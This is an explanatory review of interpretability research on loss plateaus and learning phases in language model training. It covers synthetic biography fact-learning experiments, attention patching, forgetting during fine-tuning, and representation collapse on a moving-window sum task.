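# Learning phases and attention-circuit plateaus in language model training

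## What are training phases, loss plateaus and attention circuits?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Improvement looks steady when averaged over a lot of text, but it is often uneven on particular tasks, where performance can stay flat for thousands of steps and then rise over far fewer. Researchers who look inside models during these flat periods have often found changes, usually in the parts that carry information from one word to another. Research on learning phases tries to establish what these changes are and whether they cause the later improvement.

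### Loss, steps and checkpoints

Suppose a text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". The model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "Paris". If that probability was 1, the penalty is zero. If it was one half, the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. If the model spread its probability evenly over 100 candidates, including "Paris", the penalty is ln 100, about 4.6. The loss is the average of this penalty over many tokens, measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of L is what a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over e^L options.

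A language model can get worse at a particular task even while its loss falls. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports an example in Pythia 160M, a small model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. On a fixed sample of text, the model's loss fell from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000, which is like going from an even choice among 42 options to an even choice among 15. Over part of that stretch, the model got worse at choosing which of two people in a sentence receives something. Its accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the loss fell at every checkpoint measured.

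A step is one adjustment of the weights. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, calculates which way to move each weight to lower that loss, and moves it slightly in that direction. If a batch holds 1,000 passages of 2,000 tokens each, a step covers 2 million tokens, and 1,000 steps cover 2 billion. Papers report how far a model has trained in either steps or tokens, and the same step number in two runs can mean very different amounts of text.

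A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in training. Almost all findings in this field depend on comparing checkpoints, so their spacing matters. A change that happens between two neighbouring checkpoints looks instantaneous, even if it was gradual. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one.

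The seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and often the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in seed can reach the same ability at different moments, so careful researchers train several and report the average. But if five runs each jump at a different step, the average curve rises gradually even though none of the individual runs did.

### What an attention head does

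The models in this literature are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of them that much later work uses. At every position in the text, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

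A standard layer has a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and researchers think it stores much of a model's factual knowledge. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at earlier positions and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Without attention heads, a model could predict the next token only from the current one.

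How much a head takes from each position is its attention pattern. For the current token, the head computes a score for every token it can see (the current one and those before it). It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation called the softmax. The results are positive and sum to one, and the head uses them as mixing weights: it takes a vector from each visible position, multiplies it by that position's weight and adds up the products. Here are two possible patterns, with invented numbers, for a head working at the last token of a five-token text:

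| | The | capital | of | France | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sparse attention | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

In the sparse pattern, 90% of the attention weight at "is" goes to "capital" and "France", the two words that determine the answer, compared with 40% in the uniform pattern.

The difference is larger with 100 tokens than with five. Uniform attention gives each token 1%, so if a single name determines the answer, the other 99 tokens make up 99% of the mixture. For the name to get 90% while the other tokens have equal scores, its score has to exceed theirs by ln 891, or about 6.8. A model with fresh random weights usually has scores close together, so its heads begin near uniform attention and training has to produce gaps of that size.

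Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that a head's attention pattern is separable from the content it moves. One set of weights determines which positions the head draws on, and another determines what it takes from them and what it adds at the destination. An experimenter can therefore copy one model's attention pattern into another and let the second model learn what information to move between those positions. Several experiments on plateaus depend on this.

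A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Many circuits span layers, because all layers add to the same residual stream and a head in one layer can write information that a head in a later layer reads. The best-known example is a pair of heads that lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The later head of the pair is called an induction head. Trained models often contain several heads that do the same job, so it can be hard to say where a circuit ends or how many copies of it there are.

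### Phases and plateaus

A phase is a stretch of training in which a model has a characteristic behaviour or internal structure. Phases defined by behaviour may have different boundaries from those defined by structure, since a model's attention patterns can be halfway to a new arrangement while its answers are no better than before.

Engineers also use "phase" in a different sense, to mean a planned segment of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly released language models, describes a second phase in the training of its largest model. This phase used new data, restarted the step counter at one and raised the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) back to its peak over 1,000 steps. A change in the loss at such a boundary may reflect the new data alone. Partly for this reason, Olsson and colleagues checked whether the sudden change they had found coincided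 with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it did not.

A plateau is a stretch of training in which performance on a task barely changes before it improves. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) observed one in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained a small transformer on sequences containing two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two, which the model had to label. There were five labels, paired with images at random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise the answers. Guessing uniformly among the five labels would give 20% accuracy and a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The model soon reached 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2, and stayed there for a long time, because it had learned to split its probability between the two labels in the sequence but not which of them belonged to the third image.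 Then the loss dropped to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

The curve then went flat again, but this later flatness is saturation, which happens when there is little left to learn. A plateau and saturation can look identical on a graph, so someone watching a run without knowing the best achievable loss could not tell from the curve alone whether the model had finished learning or was stuck. A calculated reference level helps. In the factual recall experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the plateau lies at the best loss a model can reach when it has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual, so there is clearly more to learn.

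The drop that ended the plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiment is a phase change, a short stretch of training in which behaviour or structure changes quickly. Olsson and colleagues tentatively compared the phase change they observed to ice melting. Many papers instead use "phase transition", a physics term with a stricter meaning. Hong and Hong (2025) explain in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that physicists use the term when a large-scale property of a system (the order parameter) changes character as an outside condition (the control parameter) crosses a critical value. The usual example is water turning to vapour, where density is the order parameter and temperature is the control parameter. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition and grows continuously from zero in a second-order one.

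Some work on neural networks does follow this standard. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that first- and second-order transitions exist in the loss landscape of deep networks, that is, in the way loss depends on the weights. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses the framework for measurement, with the training step as the control parameter and 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model as data. Most authors use "phase transition" more loosely, and on its own the term usually means little more than a fairly fast change. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) applies it to any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, applies it to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations, without assuming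 that these happen together or discontinuously.

### How to connect a circuit with a behaviour

The easiest way to look for a link between a new circuit and a new ability is to measure both at every checkpoint and see whether they appear together. Olsson and colleagues found such a coincidence across dozens of models, which makes chance very unlikely, but the two could still share a common cause. They suggested that the model might learn at that moment how to combine its layers at all, enabling both the circuit they were tracking and other mechanisms that contribute to the ability. With only 15 checkpoints, two changes can also seem simultaneous when one came well before the other. Timing can do more to refute a link than to prove it, because a circuit that forms only after an ability has appeared cannot be what first produced it.

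Ablation goes further by switching off a component, typically by setting a head's output to zero, and checking what the model can no longer do. If an ability disappears, the model was relying on that component in some way. The reliance may be indirect, since removing a head can disrupt feed-forward layers that had adjusted to its output, and the damage then says little about the head's own job. If the ability survives, the component may still matter. When Singh and colleagues switched off the strongest of the eight heads in their model's second layer, accuracy stayed at around 98%. It was also around 98% when they kept only that head and switched off the other seven. The first test alone might have suggested that the strongest head hardly mattered. Ablating a finished model also shows only what the model uses now, while the question about plateaus is what allowed it to improve earlier in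 training. To answer that, researchers have to suppress the circuit during training and see whether the ability still appears, or appears late.

Experimenters can also supply the circuit early. Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model, then trained a second one from scratch while forcing it to use the reference model's attention patterns, a method called training-time attention patching here. When the patterns came from after the reference model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. Because changing the patterns removed the delay, this is strong evidence that the lack of good attention patterns was delaying learning. It does not identify which patterns mattered, since the second model received all of them at once, and Zucchet and colleagues needed separate measurements to argue for a particular circuit. It also does not prove that a model can learn the task only this way. If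 the plateau remains, the result is ambiguous too. Singh and colleagues supplied one part of their circuit from the first step and still saw a plateau and a sudden drop in loss, apparently because the remaining parts had yet to form.

A related test, checkpoint attention patching, requires no further training. The researcher runs an early checkpoint with attention patterns copied from a later one. If the early checkpoint now answers correctly, the only thing it lacked was the right attention patterns. If it still fails, the rest of the model may not yet have adapted to the new patterns.

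Which of these tests are run on a given model depends on how much compute they require. Timing tests need only saved checkpoints, which exist for some fairly large models. Ablation needs many extra runs of each checkpoint, and Olsson and colleagues did it only for their small models. Intervening during training requires repeating the training each time, so the evidence from interventions comes almost entirely from small transformers on artificial tasks.

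## What phases does a model pass through when it learns facts?

To find out when a model learns a fact, a researcher needs to know how often it appeared in training, which is very hard to establish for ordinary web text. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. They measured throughout training how well the models could fill in the biographical details.

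### The biographies

The dataset adapts one that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced in 2023. A program first creates a population of 64,000 people in the standard experiment. Each person has a unique full name, built from a list of 900 first and middle names and a list of 1,000 last names. Each person also has six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The program draws these attributes independently, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's version the current city depended on the employer.

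To write a biography, the program picks a sentence template for each attribute, inserts the name and the value, and puts the six sentences in random order. One result is "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." Each attribute has 25 templates, and the program randomly chooses 20 for training and 5 for testing separately for each person. The model therefore sees all the templates during training, but in tests it must complete sentences it has never seen with that person's name. The program also writes a new biography each time a person comes up in training. With 20 choices for each of six sentences and 720 possible orders, there are about 46 billion possible training biographies per person.

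This variety is meant to separate knowledge of a fact from memory of a sentence. In a similar experiment, reported in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the architecture of Pythia 160M on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had only one biography, the model got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time on the sentences it had trained on, but 15% of the time when the wording was new. With five biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both. Zucchet and colleagues also found that some variety in wording was necessary and that shuffling the sentences was crucial.

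In the biography templates, the name and the words that identify the attribute always come before the value. A model that knows the person can in principle predict the value perfectly, so next-token prediction also tests factual knowledge, without the need to fine-tune every checkpoint to answer questions first. The standard model has 8 layers and 44 million parameters (not counting those that turn tokens into vectors), and it trains for 16,000 steps on 128 biographies at a time. By the end, it has seen each of the 64,000 people about 32 times.

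### The no-knowledge baseline

Zucchet and colleagues tracked attribute loss and attribute accuracy. Attribute loss is the model's loss on the values alone, summed over the tokens of each value and then averaged over the six attributes, so a long university name counts as much as a short one. Attribute accuracy is the share of values for which the model gets every token right. A model that misses the first token of "Erasmus University, Rotterdam" but gets the rest right receives no credit, because completing a name that has already begun requires no knowledge of the person.

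For birthplaces, the baseline is the lowest loss a model can reach if it has learned that 800 cities are equally common but not who was born in which. Its best strategy is to give each city a probability of 1/800, for a loss of ln 800. The table repeats this calculation for every attribute, using list sizes from Zucchet and colleagues. The number of dates comes from multiplying 200 years, 12 months and 31 days. The program draws these separately, so some birth dates are impossible, such as 31 February.

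| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowledge of the person (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.68 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.21 |
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 11.22 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

The no-knowledge baseline is therefore about 6.8 nats, equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 880 options. A model at this level would guess about 0.3% of values correctly. A model whose attribute loss on the test sentences is below 6.8 must have learned something about particular people, because the attributes are random and can't be inferred from anything else in the text.

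### General statistics, a plateau, then individual facts

The first phase is very short. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its loss is about 10.4 nats per token, and many values have several tokens. The attribute loss falls to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learns which words are cities, which are companies, and which kind of value follows which kind of sentence.

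During the plateau that follows, the model completes "James Frida Zhu is a native of" with a plausible city, but it would give much the same probabilities for any other name. Attribute accuracy is close to zero. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to the slow formation of attention patterns that connect a value to the name it belongs to. Their main evidence is the training-time attention patching experiment, in which a second model with ready-made patterns had no plateau.

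The third phase begins when the plateau ends. The model starts to learn which attributes belong to which person, so the attribute loss drops below the baseline and accuracy rises. It continues to learn these individual facts for much of the remaining training.

When Zucchet and colleagues varied the population from 4,000 to 256,000 people, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion. Each person comes up half as often in a population twice as large, so this means the model has to train on each person's biographies a roughly constant number of times before it starts to learn individual facts. They took this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person to detect that attributes go with names at all. This assumes that everyone appears equally often, and the plateau changes when some people appear more than others.

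Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases when they changed the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) and the model size, up to 400 million parameters. They also found them in Hawk, a recurrent model that has no attention heads in the version they used. A recurrent model processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a running summary. Hawk also has to learn to carry the name as far as the value, so its plateau fits the idea that routing information is the bottleneck. But because Hawk plateaus without attention heads, a plateau on this task doesn't prove that attention heads are forming.

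The main learning curves and the runs with different population sizes are averages over five seeds. Most of the other results, including those on attention patching and fine-tuning, come from a single seed each, because Zucchet and colleagues saw little variation between seeds and used their compute to try more settings instead.

Other experiments provide some independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues saw a plateau in their biography experiment whether each person had one biography, five, or a varying number. Their biographies were fixed in advance and repeated during training, so the plateau does not depend on an endless supply of new wording. They also compared a checkpoint from the plateau with a later one and found that the earlier model's answers to any one template were more alike, as expected if it relied on the template and largely ignored the name. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports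 a similar staged pattern in a simpler synthetic task, where each fact is a source paired with a target.

### Confident answers about unseen people

A model on the plateau ignores names, so it should predict attributes as well for unfamiliar people as for people in its training data. This changes in the third phase. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Shortly after the plateau, the attribute loss for these people rose above the no-knowledge baseline, at about the time the loss for familiar people fell below it.

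A loss above the baseline means the model is making confident wrong guesses. Suppose it gives one city a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the other 799. For a stranger, the favoured city is almost always wrong, and the loss is then ln 7,990, or about 9.0 nats. Spreading the probability evenly over all 800 cities would give a loss of only 6.7 nats. Zucchet and colleagues call these wrong answers hallucinations, the usual term for confident false statements by a language model.

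The model was less confident about people it had not trained on than about those it had. On average, it gave its top answer a lower probability and spread the rest more widely. This difference might help to detect hallucinations, but Zucchet and colleagues measured it only as an average over many people, and they describe this part of their work as preliminary. They suggest, but did not test, that overlap between names may be responsible. If the model stores facts under an internal representation of each name, an unfamiliar name could retrieve facts stored under a similar one.

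### What new facts do to old ones

The hallucinations matter for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new data. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on between 1,000 and 16,000 new people, it initially made confident wrong predictions about them. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The drop was larger with more new people. The model did learn about the new people eventually, after longer fine-tuning.

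The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which mostly rules out the explanation that the unfamiliar names disrupted them and left the stored facts intact but out of reach. Zucchet and colleagues then trained a network with no attention, only a single feed-forward layer of 256 units, to associate 8,192 random keys with 30 possible values. When they taught it new pairs, it lost the old ones in much the same way. They concluded that the damage happens mainly in the feed-forward layers, where new associations overwrite old ones.

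Fine-tuning on people who were already in the main training data did not cause this rapid collapse. In one run, each of 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as each of 120,000 other people, and after the main training the model could recall about half of the facts about the others. Fine-tuning on those 120,000 people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70%.

A common remedy is replay, mixing some of the old data in with the new. Zucchet and colleagues tried this with 4,000 new people, varying the old material from about a third of the biographies to about 97% (calculated from their sampling weights). Replay helped the model recover lost facts and reduced the final damage. It is less clear whether replay also softens the initial collapse. They write in the main text that it partly does, but in the caption of the corresponding figure that it does not.

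Wang and colleagues got better results from much less replay. They trained their models on 20,000 new people and stopped once the models had learned them. Without replay, accuracy on the first token of the old facts fell from about 95% to 9% in the Pythia model, and to 25% in a model with the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B. When old biographies made up a tenth of the training mix, the Qwen model stayed at 94%. It still scored 83% when the replay covered only half of the old people. Even if it got every fact about that half right, it must have got at least about two thirds of the facts right for the people who were never replayed, so replaying some facts seems to protect others too. But these scores were measured at the end of training, so they don't rule out an early collapse, like the one Zucchet and colleagues saw, followed by a recovery.

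Some knowledge of the old facts survives training on new ones. Zucchet and colleagues found that attribute loss could return almost to the baseline while accuracy on the old people remained above zero. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight openly released models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then continued training on unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers, but remained much better at judging whether a proposed answer was correct. They had also learned to recognise each answer before they could produce it. Attribute loss and attribute accuracy both measure production, so they can make forgetting look more complete than it is.

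A model can also forget new facts while it is still being trained on them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained several models further on new documents. Their factual accuracy often rose early and then fell back, even as their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) steadily improved.

### Small gains that accumulate and fade

An earlier study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), gives a different picture of fact learning, without any plateau. The researchers used OLMo, a language model whose developers released its training data and many of its checkpoints. They resumed the original training of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Every 100 steps, they replaced part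 of the batch with short passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some ten times in paraphrase, and some only once. At every step, they measured the log probability the model gave to the right phrase in 1,800 fill-in-the-blank tests.

Each time the model trained on a passage, the right phrases became more probable over the next few steps. This gain then faded until the model trained on the passage again, which produced another gain. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model also forgot them faster, and the two methods had reached a similar level 2,000 steps into the experiment. Forgetting slowed over time, with the model losing about the same fraction of its gain between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 100 and 200. Chang and colleagues call this a power law,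 though they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps.

From this they derived a "learnability threshold". If a fact comes up so rarely that each gain vanishes before the next one arrives, the gains never build up, however long training lasts. More common facts gain probability until the model starts to give them as answers. This is a hypothesis extrapolated from the forgetting curves, and they did not train a model long enough to watch a fact cross the threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also describes a threshold frequency for learning facts, which varies with model size.

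Zucchet and colleagues think their results agree with those of Chang and colleagues. They found faster forgetting, but attribute this to a more drastic change of data. That is plausible, because during their fine-tuning without replay, every biography was about a new person, whereas OLMo continued to train mostly on its usual text. Batch size may also have contributed. When Chang and colleagues reduced their batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the number in Zucchet and colleagues' standard runs, the model forgot faster.

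But the agreement concerns only the third phase. Zucchet and colleagues' standard run covers at most about 1 billion tokens, while the earliest OLMo checkpoint had already trained on 170 billion. By then the model could presumably recall facts, so any plateau would have ended. Chang and colleagues noticed that the 1-billion-parameter model learned much more erratically at its earliest checkpoint than later. They suggested that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts stably, and that small models need more. The erratic learning might be a sign of an earlier phase, though it is not the same as a plateau.

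Gradual accumulation cannot explain the plateau by itself. It could explain why accuracy stays near zero for a while, since the probability of the right answer can rise a long way before that answer becomes the most likely one. But those gains would lower the attribute loss much earlier, and that loss stays flat during the plateau. Either the biographies the model sees in that period leave almost no usable trace of individual facts, or the trace disappears before the model sees the same person again. In a conference talk about their work, Zucchet and colleagues concluded that models forget the data they see during the plateau. They inferred this from the flat loss and did not track particular facts that appeared only in that period.

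The two studies also report different results on whether learning gets easier as training goes on. Chang and colleagues found that OLMo gained no more from a passage late in training than early on. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people after another, and it learned each new group more easily than the last until the learning rate became very low. They believe the improvement came from better attention patterns. If so, both results make sense, because their model was still forming these patterns, while OLMo would have formed its own long before the first test.

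### Facts in natural text

The biography experiment is hard to repeat with real facts because there is no obvious way to calculate the baseline. Real names correlate with birthplace, so a model can score above chance without knowing who the person is. Studies of natural text therefore track accuracy, and most of them start testing too late in training, or test too rarely, to detect a short plateau.

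*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracks factual accuracy across 40 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, the first taken after 20 billion tokens. The correct name was among the model's ten most likely answers fairly early, but it did not yet rank first. This looks like a shift from plausible answers to specific ones, but it could equally be gradual accumulation. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studies the same model family in 12 languages, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps from the start of training to step 50,000. It uses this spacing because preliminary experiments showed the largest changes early in training.

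The evidence from natural text is better for the gains and losses that Chang and colleagues described. *LMEnt* (2025) presents a set of models trained on Wikipedia and an index of where the data mentions each person, place or thing. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, already answered some questions correctly at the first test, after 20,000 steps. From then on, it both learned and forgot facts between tests. It learned more frequent facts more easily, but it forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. The tests were about 650 million tokens apart, so they could easily have missed an initial plateau.

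The clearest sequence of phases in natural text comes from a related task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they fitted a simple statistical model to test whether the names' frequency in training, their order in the question, or the true sizes best predicted the answers. In the 13-billion- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, these factors dominated one after another, in that order. At the first available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest factor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included 8 of the 9 versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually the wrong answer, so the model was probably not drawing on partial knowledge.

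The early preference for common names resembles the first phase of the biography experiment, in which the model learns general statistics but has not yet learned facts about individuals. In the second phase, the comparison model adopts a new wrong strategy, favouring whichever name comes first or last, whereas the biography model keeps predicting the overall distribution. Comparison is also harder because it requires two facts and a judgement about them. After the trillions of training tokens that Chan and colleagues examined, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters were still choosing by position. Their curves alone cannot show whether they were on a very long plateau or would never have learned the task.

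## What is the model building while its loss stands still?

During the plateau, the biography model ignores names and its attribute loss hardly changes, although training still adjusts its weights at every step. To learn what these adjustments were building, Zucchet and colleagues started with what other researchers had found inside trained language models that can recall facts.

### The factual recall circuit

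In the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", the model has to predict "Shanghai" from the residual stream at "of". The word "of" doesn't identify anyone. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the name is several tokens back, spread over three positions.

The circuit first combines the parts of the name. Attention heads in early layers move information from "James" and "Frida" to "Zhu", the last token of the name. The last name alone doesn't identify a person, because there are only 1,000 last names for 64,000 people, so about 64 people share each one.

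Once a single vector represents the whole name, the feed-forward layers at "Zhu" can use it to look up the person's stored attributes, such as his birthplace, university and employer, and add them to the residual stream. They have to add several at once because the text up to "Zhu" doesn't show that this sentence will be about a birthplace.

When the model reaches "of", it has processed "is a native of" and can predict that a birthplace should follow. Heads in late layers then attend from "of" back to "Zhu" and retrieve the birthplace from the information stored there, which gives "Shanghai" a high probability.

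This account goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which studied trained models by intervening on the attention between chosen positions. Information from the words that state the relation (here "is a native of") reached the final position first, followed by information from the subject (here the name). By then, early feed-forward layers had added many of the subject's attributes to the representation at its last token. But the attention heads that fetched the attribute often held links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so models can store facts in attention heads as well as in feed-forward layers.

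*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that the last step is more complicated. On prompts such as a name followed by "plays the sport of", several kinds of head contribute, and their contributions add up. In the biography example, a relation head would attend to "native of" and promote cities in general, whoever the sentence is about. A subject head would attend to "Zhu" and promote Shanghai, but perhaps also his employer, since such heads can promote attributes irrelevant to the prompt. Mixed heads attend to both places and have both effects. The model predicts Shanghai because it is the only answer that all of these heads promote.

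Seen this way, a model on the no-knowledge baseline behaves as if it had relation heads and no working subject heads.

### Training with borrowed attention patterns

The recall circuit needs attention in two places, to gather the name and to fetch the attribute. If the plateau lasts as long as it does because this attention is slow to form, a model that has it from the start should learn facts without delay. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with training-time attention patching, which works as follows:

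1. Train a reference model in the usual way and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Choose one of these checkpoints and freeze it.
3. Start a second model from the same initial weights as the reference model.
4. For every batch, run the frozen checkpoint on the biographies and record the attention pattern of each head. Then run the second model on the same biographies, with the recorded patterns in place of the ones it would have computed, and update its weights.

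The frozen checkpoint has to process every batch because attention patterns depend on the text. The second model receives only these patterns from it. It still has to learn what its heads should carry from one position to another, and its feed-forward layers start with random weights, so they contain no facts. Repeating the procedure with another checkpoint shows how useful the reference model's attention was at that point in training.

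The second model generally learned faster when it used attention patterns from later checkpoints of the reference model, and with patterns from after the reference model's plateau, it had no plateau at all. The reference model's attention was therefore becoming more useful for recall while its own loss stayed flat.

The exceptions were patterns from very early in training, at steps 500 and 1,000, which were worse than those of an untrained network. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the model first learning the overall distribution of attribute values. In their standard run, 500 steps cover 64,000 biographies, or one per person on average, so the model has had little chance to learn that the same name appears repeatedly with the same attributes. It can already learn which words introduce a city and which introduce an employer, and its attention shifts towards these words and away from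 the name.

This could be worse than no training, because the model would receive less information about who the sentence describes. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so at the end of "James Frida Zhu is a native of" it would give the name about three sevenths of its attention, or 43%. A head that had learned to put 90% on "native of" would leave at most 10% for the name.

Zucchet and colleagues also directly measured how much attention went to name tokens over the course of training, and found that it rose through the plateau. This fits the recall circuit, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, and that an attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, not what it passes on. For example, a head could give nearly all of its attention to "Zhu" and pass on only that the word is a surname.

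The patching experiment is stronger evidence, but it changed every head at once, so it doesn't show whether the model's progress depended on first developing the heads that gather the name, the heads that fetch the attribute, or both.

### A task with a known attention pattern

Biographies have no agreed ideal attention pattern, so no one can calculate how close a checkpoint is to one. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used small tasks for which the ideal pattern follows from the rules. In their main task, the moving-window sum, the model sees 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and has to write 16 numbers. The first output is a copy of the first input. Each later output is the sum of the input at the same position and the input before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17).

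For a shorter sequence of 5, 14, 9, 3 and 11, the answers are:

| Place | Input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | copy | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 + 14 = 19, less 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 + 9 = 23, less 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 + 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | 3 + 11 | 14 |

To write the 6 in the third place, the model needs only the 14 and the 9. The ideal attention pattern therefore uses one token for the first output and two for each later output.

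One layer with a single attention head is enough to solve the task perfectly. Gopalani and Hu trained such a model on 256 new sequences at every step, so it could not succeed by memorising examples. They kept the learning rate constant so that no scheduled change could cause a sudden improvement. Earlier work had attributed abrupt learning to the softmax. To rule this out, they removed the softmax and used the head's raw scores as mixing weights, which is known as linear attention. The plateau still appeared, though it was shorter than with the softmax.

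Their attention progress measure is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the right tokens:

APM = (sum of |A_ij| over the right pairs) / (sum of |A_ij| over all pairs)

Here A_ij is the score the head gives to token j when it computes output i. The formula uses absolute values because scores in linear attention can be negative. When the model produces the third output in the short example, it can attend to eight tokens: five inputs, the separator and the two outputs before it. If the 14 and the 9 have scores of size 7 and the other six tokens have scores of size 1, the measure for that output is 14/20, or 0.7. If all eight scores are equal, the measure is 0.25. In the full task, which has many more irrelevant tokens, equal scores would give a value below 0.1.

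The attention progress measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, much more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose notably while the loss barely decreased. The loss dropped suddenly only after that.

The arithmetic of the task suggests one reason why attention can improve for so long with little effect on the loss. Without either of the two numbers, the model has about 17 equally likely answers, for a loss of ln 17, or 2.83 nats. If it finds one number, the other can still take 16 values, each leading to a different answer, so the loss is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Finding the first number therefore lowers the loss by only 0.06 nats, and finding the second removes the remaining 2.77 nats.

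### Partial solutions, repetition and collapse

The model visibly learns part of the task before the loss drops. It soon gets the first output right, since this is only a copy, while the other 15 stay poor. Gopalani and Hu found such partial solutions in several other tasks. A model adding two numbers of up to four digits first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. A model rearranging a sequence according to instructions first learned to output the right symbols in the wrong order. The biography model's general statistics are also a partial solution, and so is the even split between two labels in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

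Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) had already reported a similar development in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*. They trained a BERT model, a transformer that fills in hidden tokens, to fill in missing entries in grids of related numbers. Before the sudden drop in loss, the model copied its input. After the drop, it predicted the missing entries, and its attention heads had patterns clearly related to the task.

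When the model gets the moving-window sum wrong, it tends to write the same number repeatedly. Gopalani and Hu measured this as the share of outputs that equal the next output. The share was low before training and reached 0.8 within about 50 steps. In correct answers it would be about 0.06, because two neighbouring sums match only if the inputs on either side of their shared number are equal.

The vectors inside the model also become alike. Gopalani and Hu measured the cosine similarity between the final hidden states (the vectors from which the model computes its next token) at different output positions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Early in training, the average rose to about 0.95, excluding the first output, which the model gets right. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse.

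The collapse happens at the attention layer. The vectors at different positions are distinct just before this layer, but nearly parallel and much longer just after it. We would expect this if the head could not yet pick out particular tokens and so added nearly the same large vector at every position, making the differences between positions small by comparison. The feed-forward layer would then receive almost the same input at every position and produce almost the same output.

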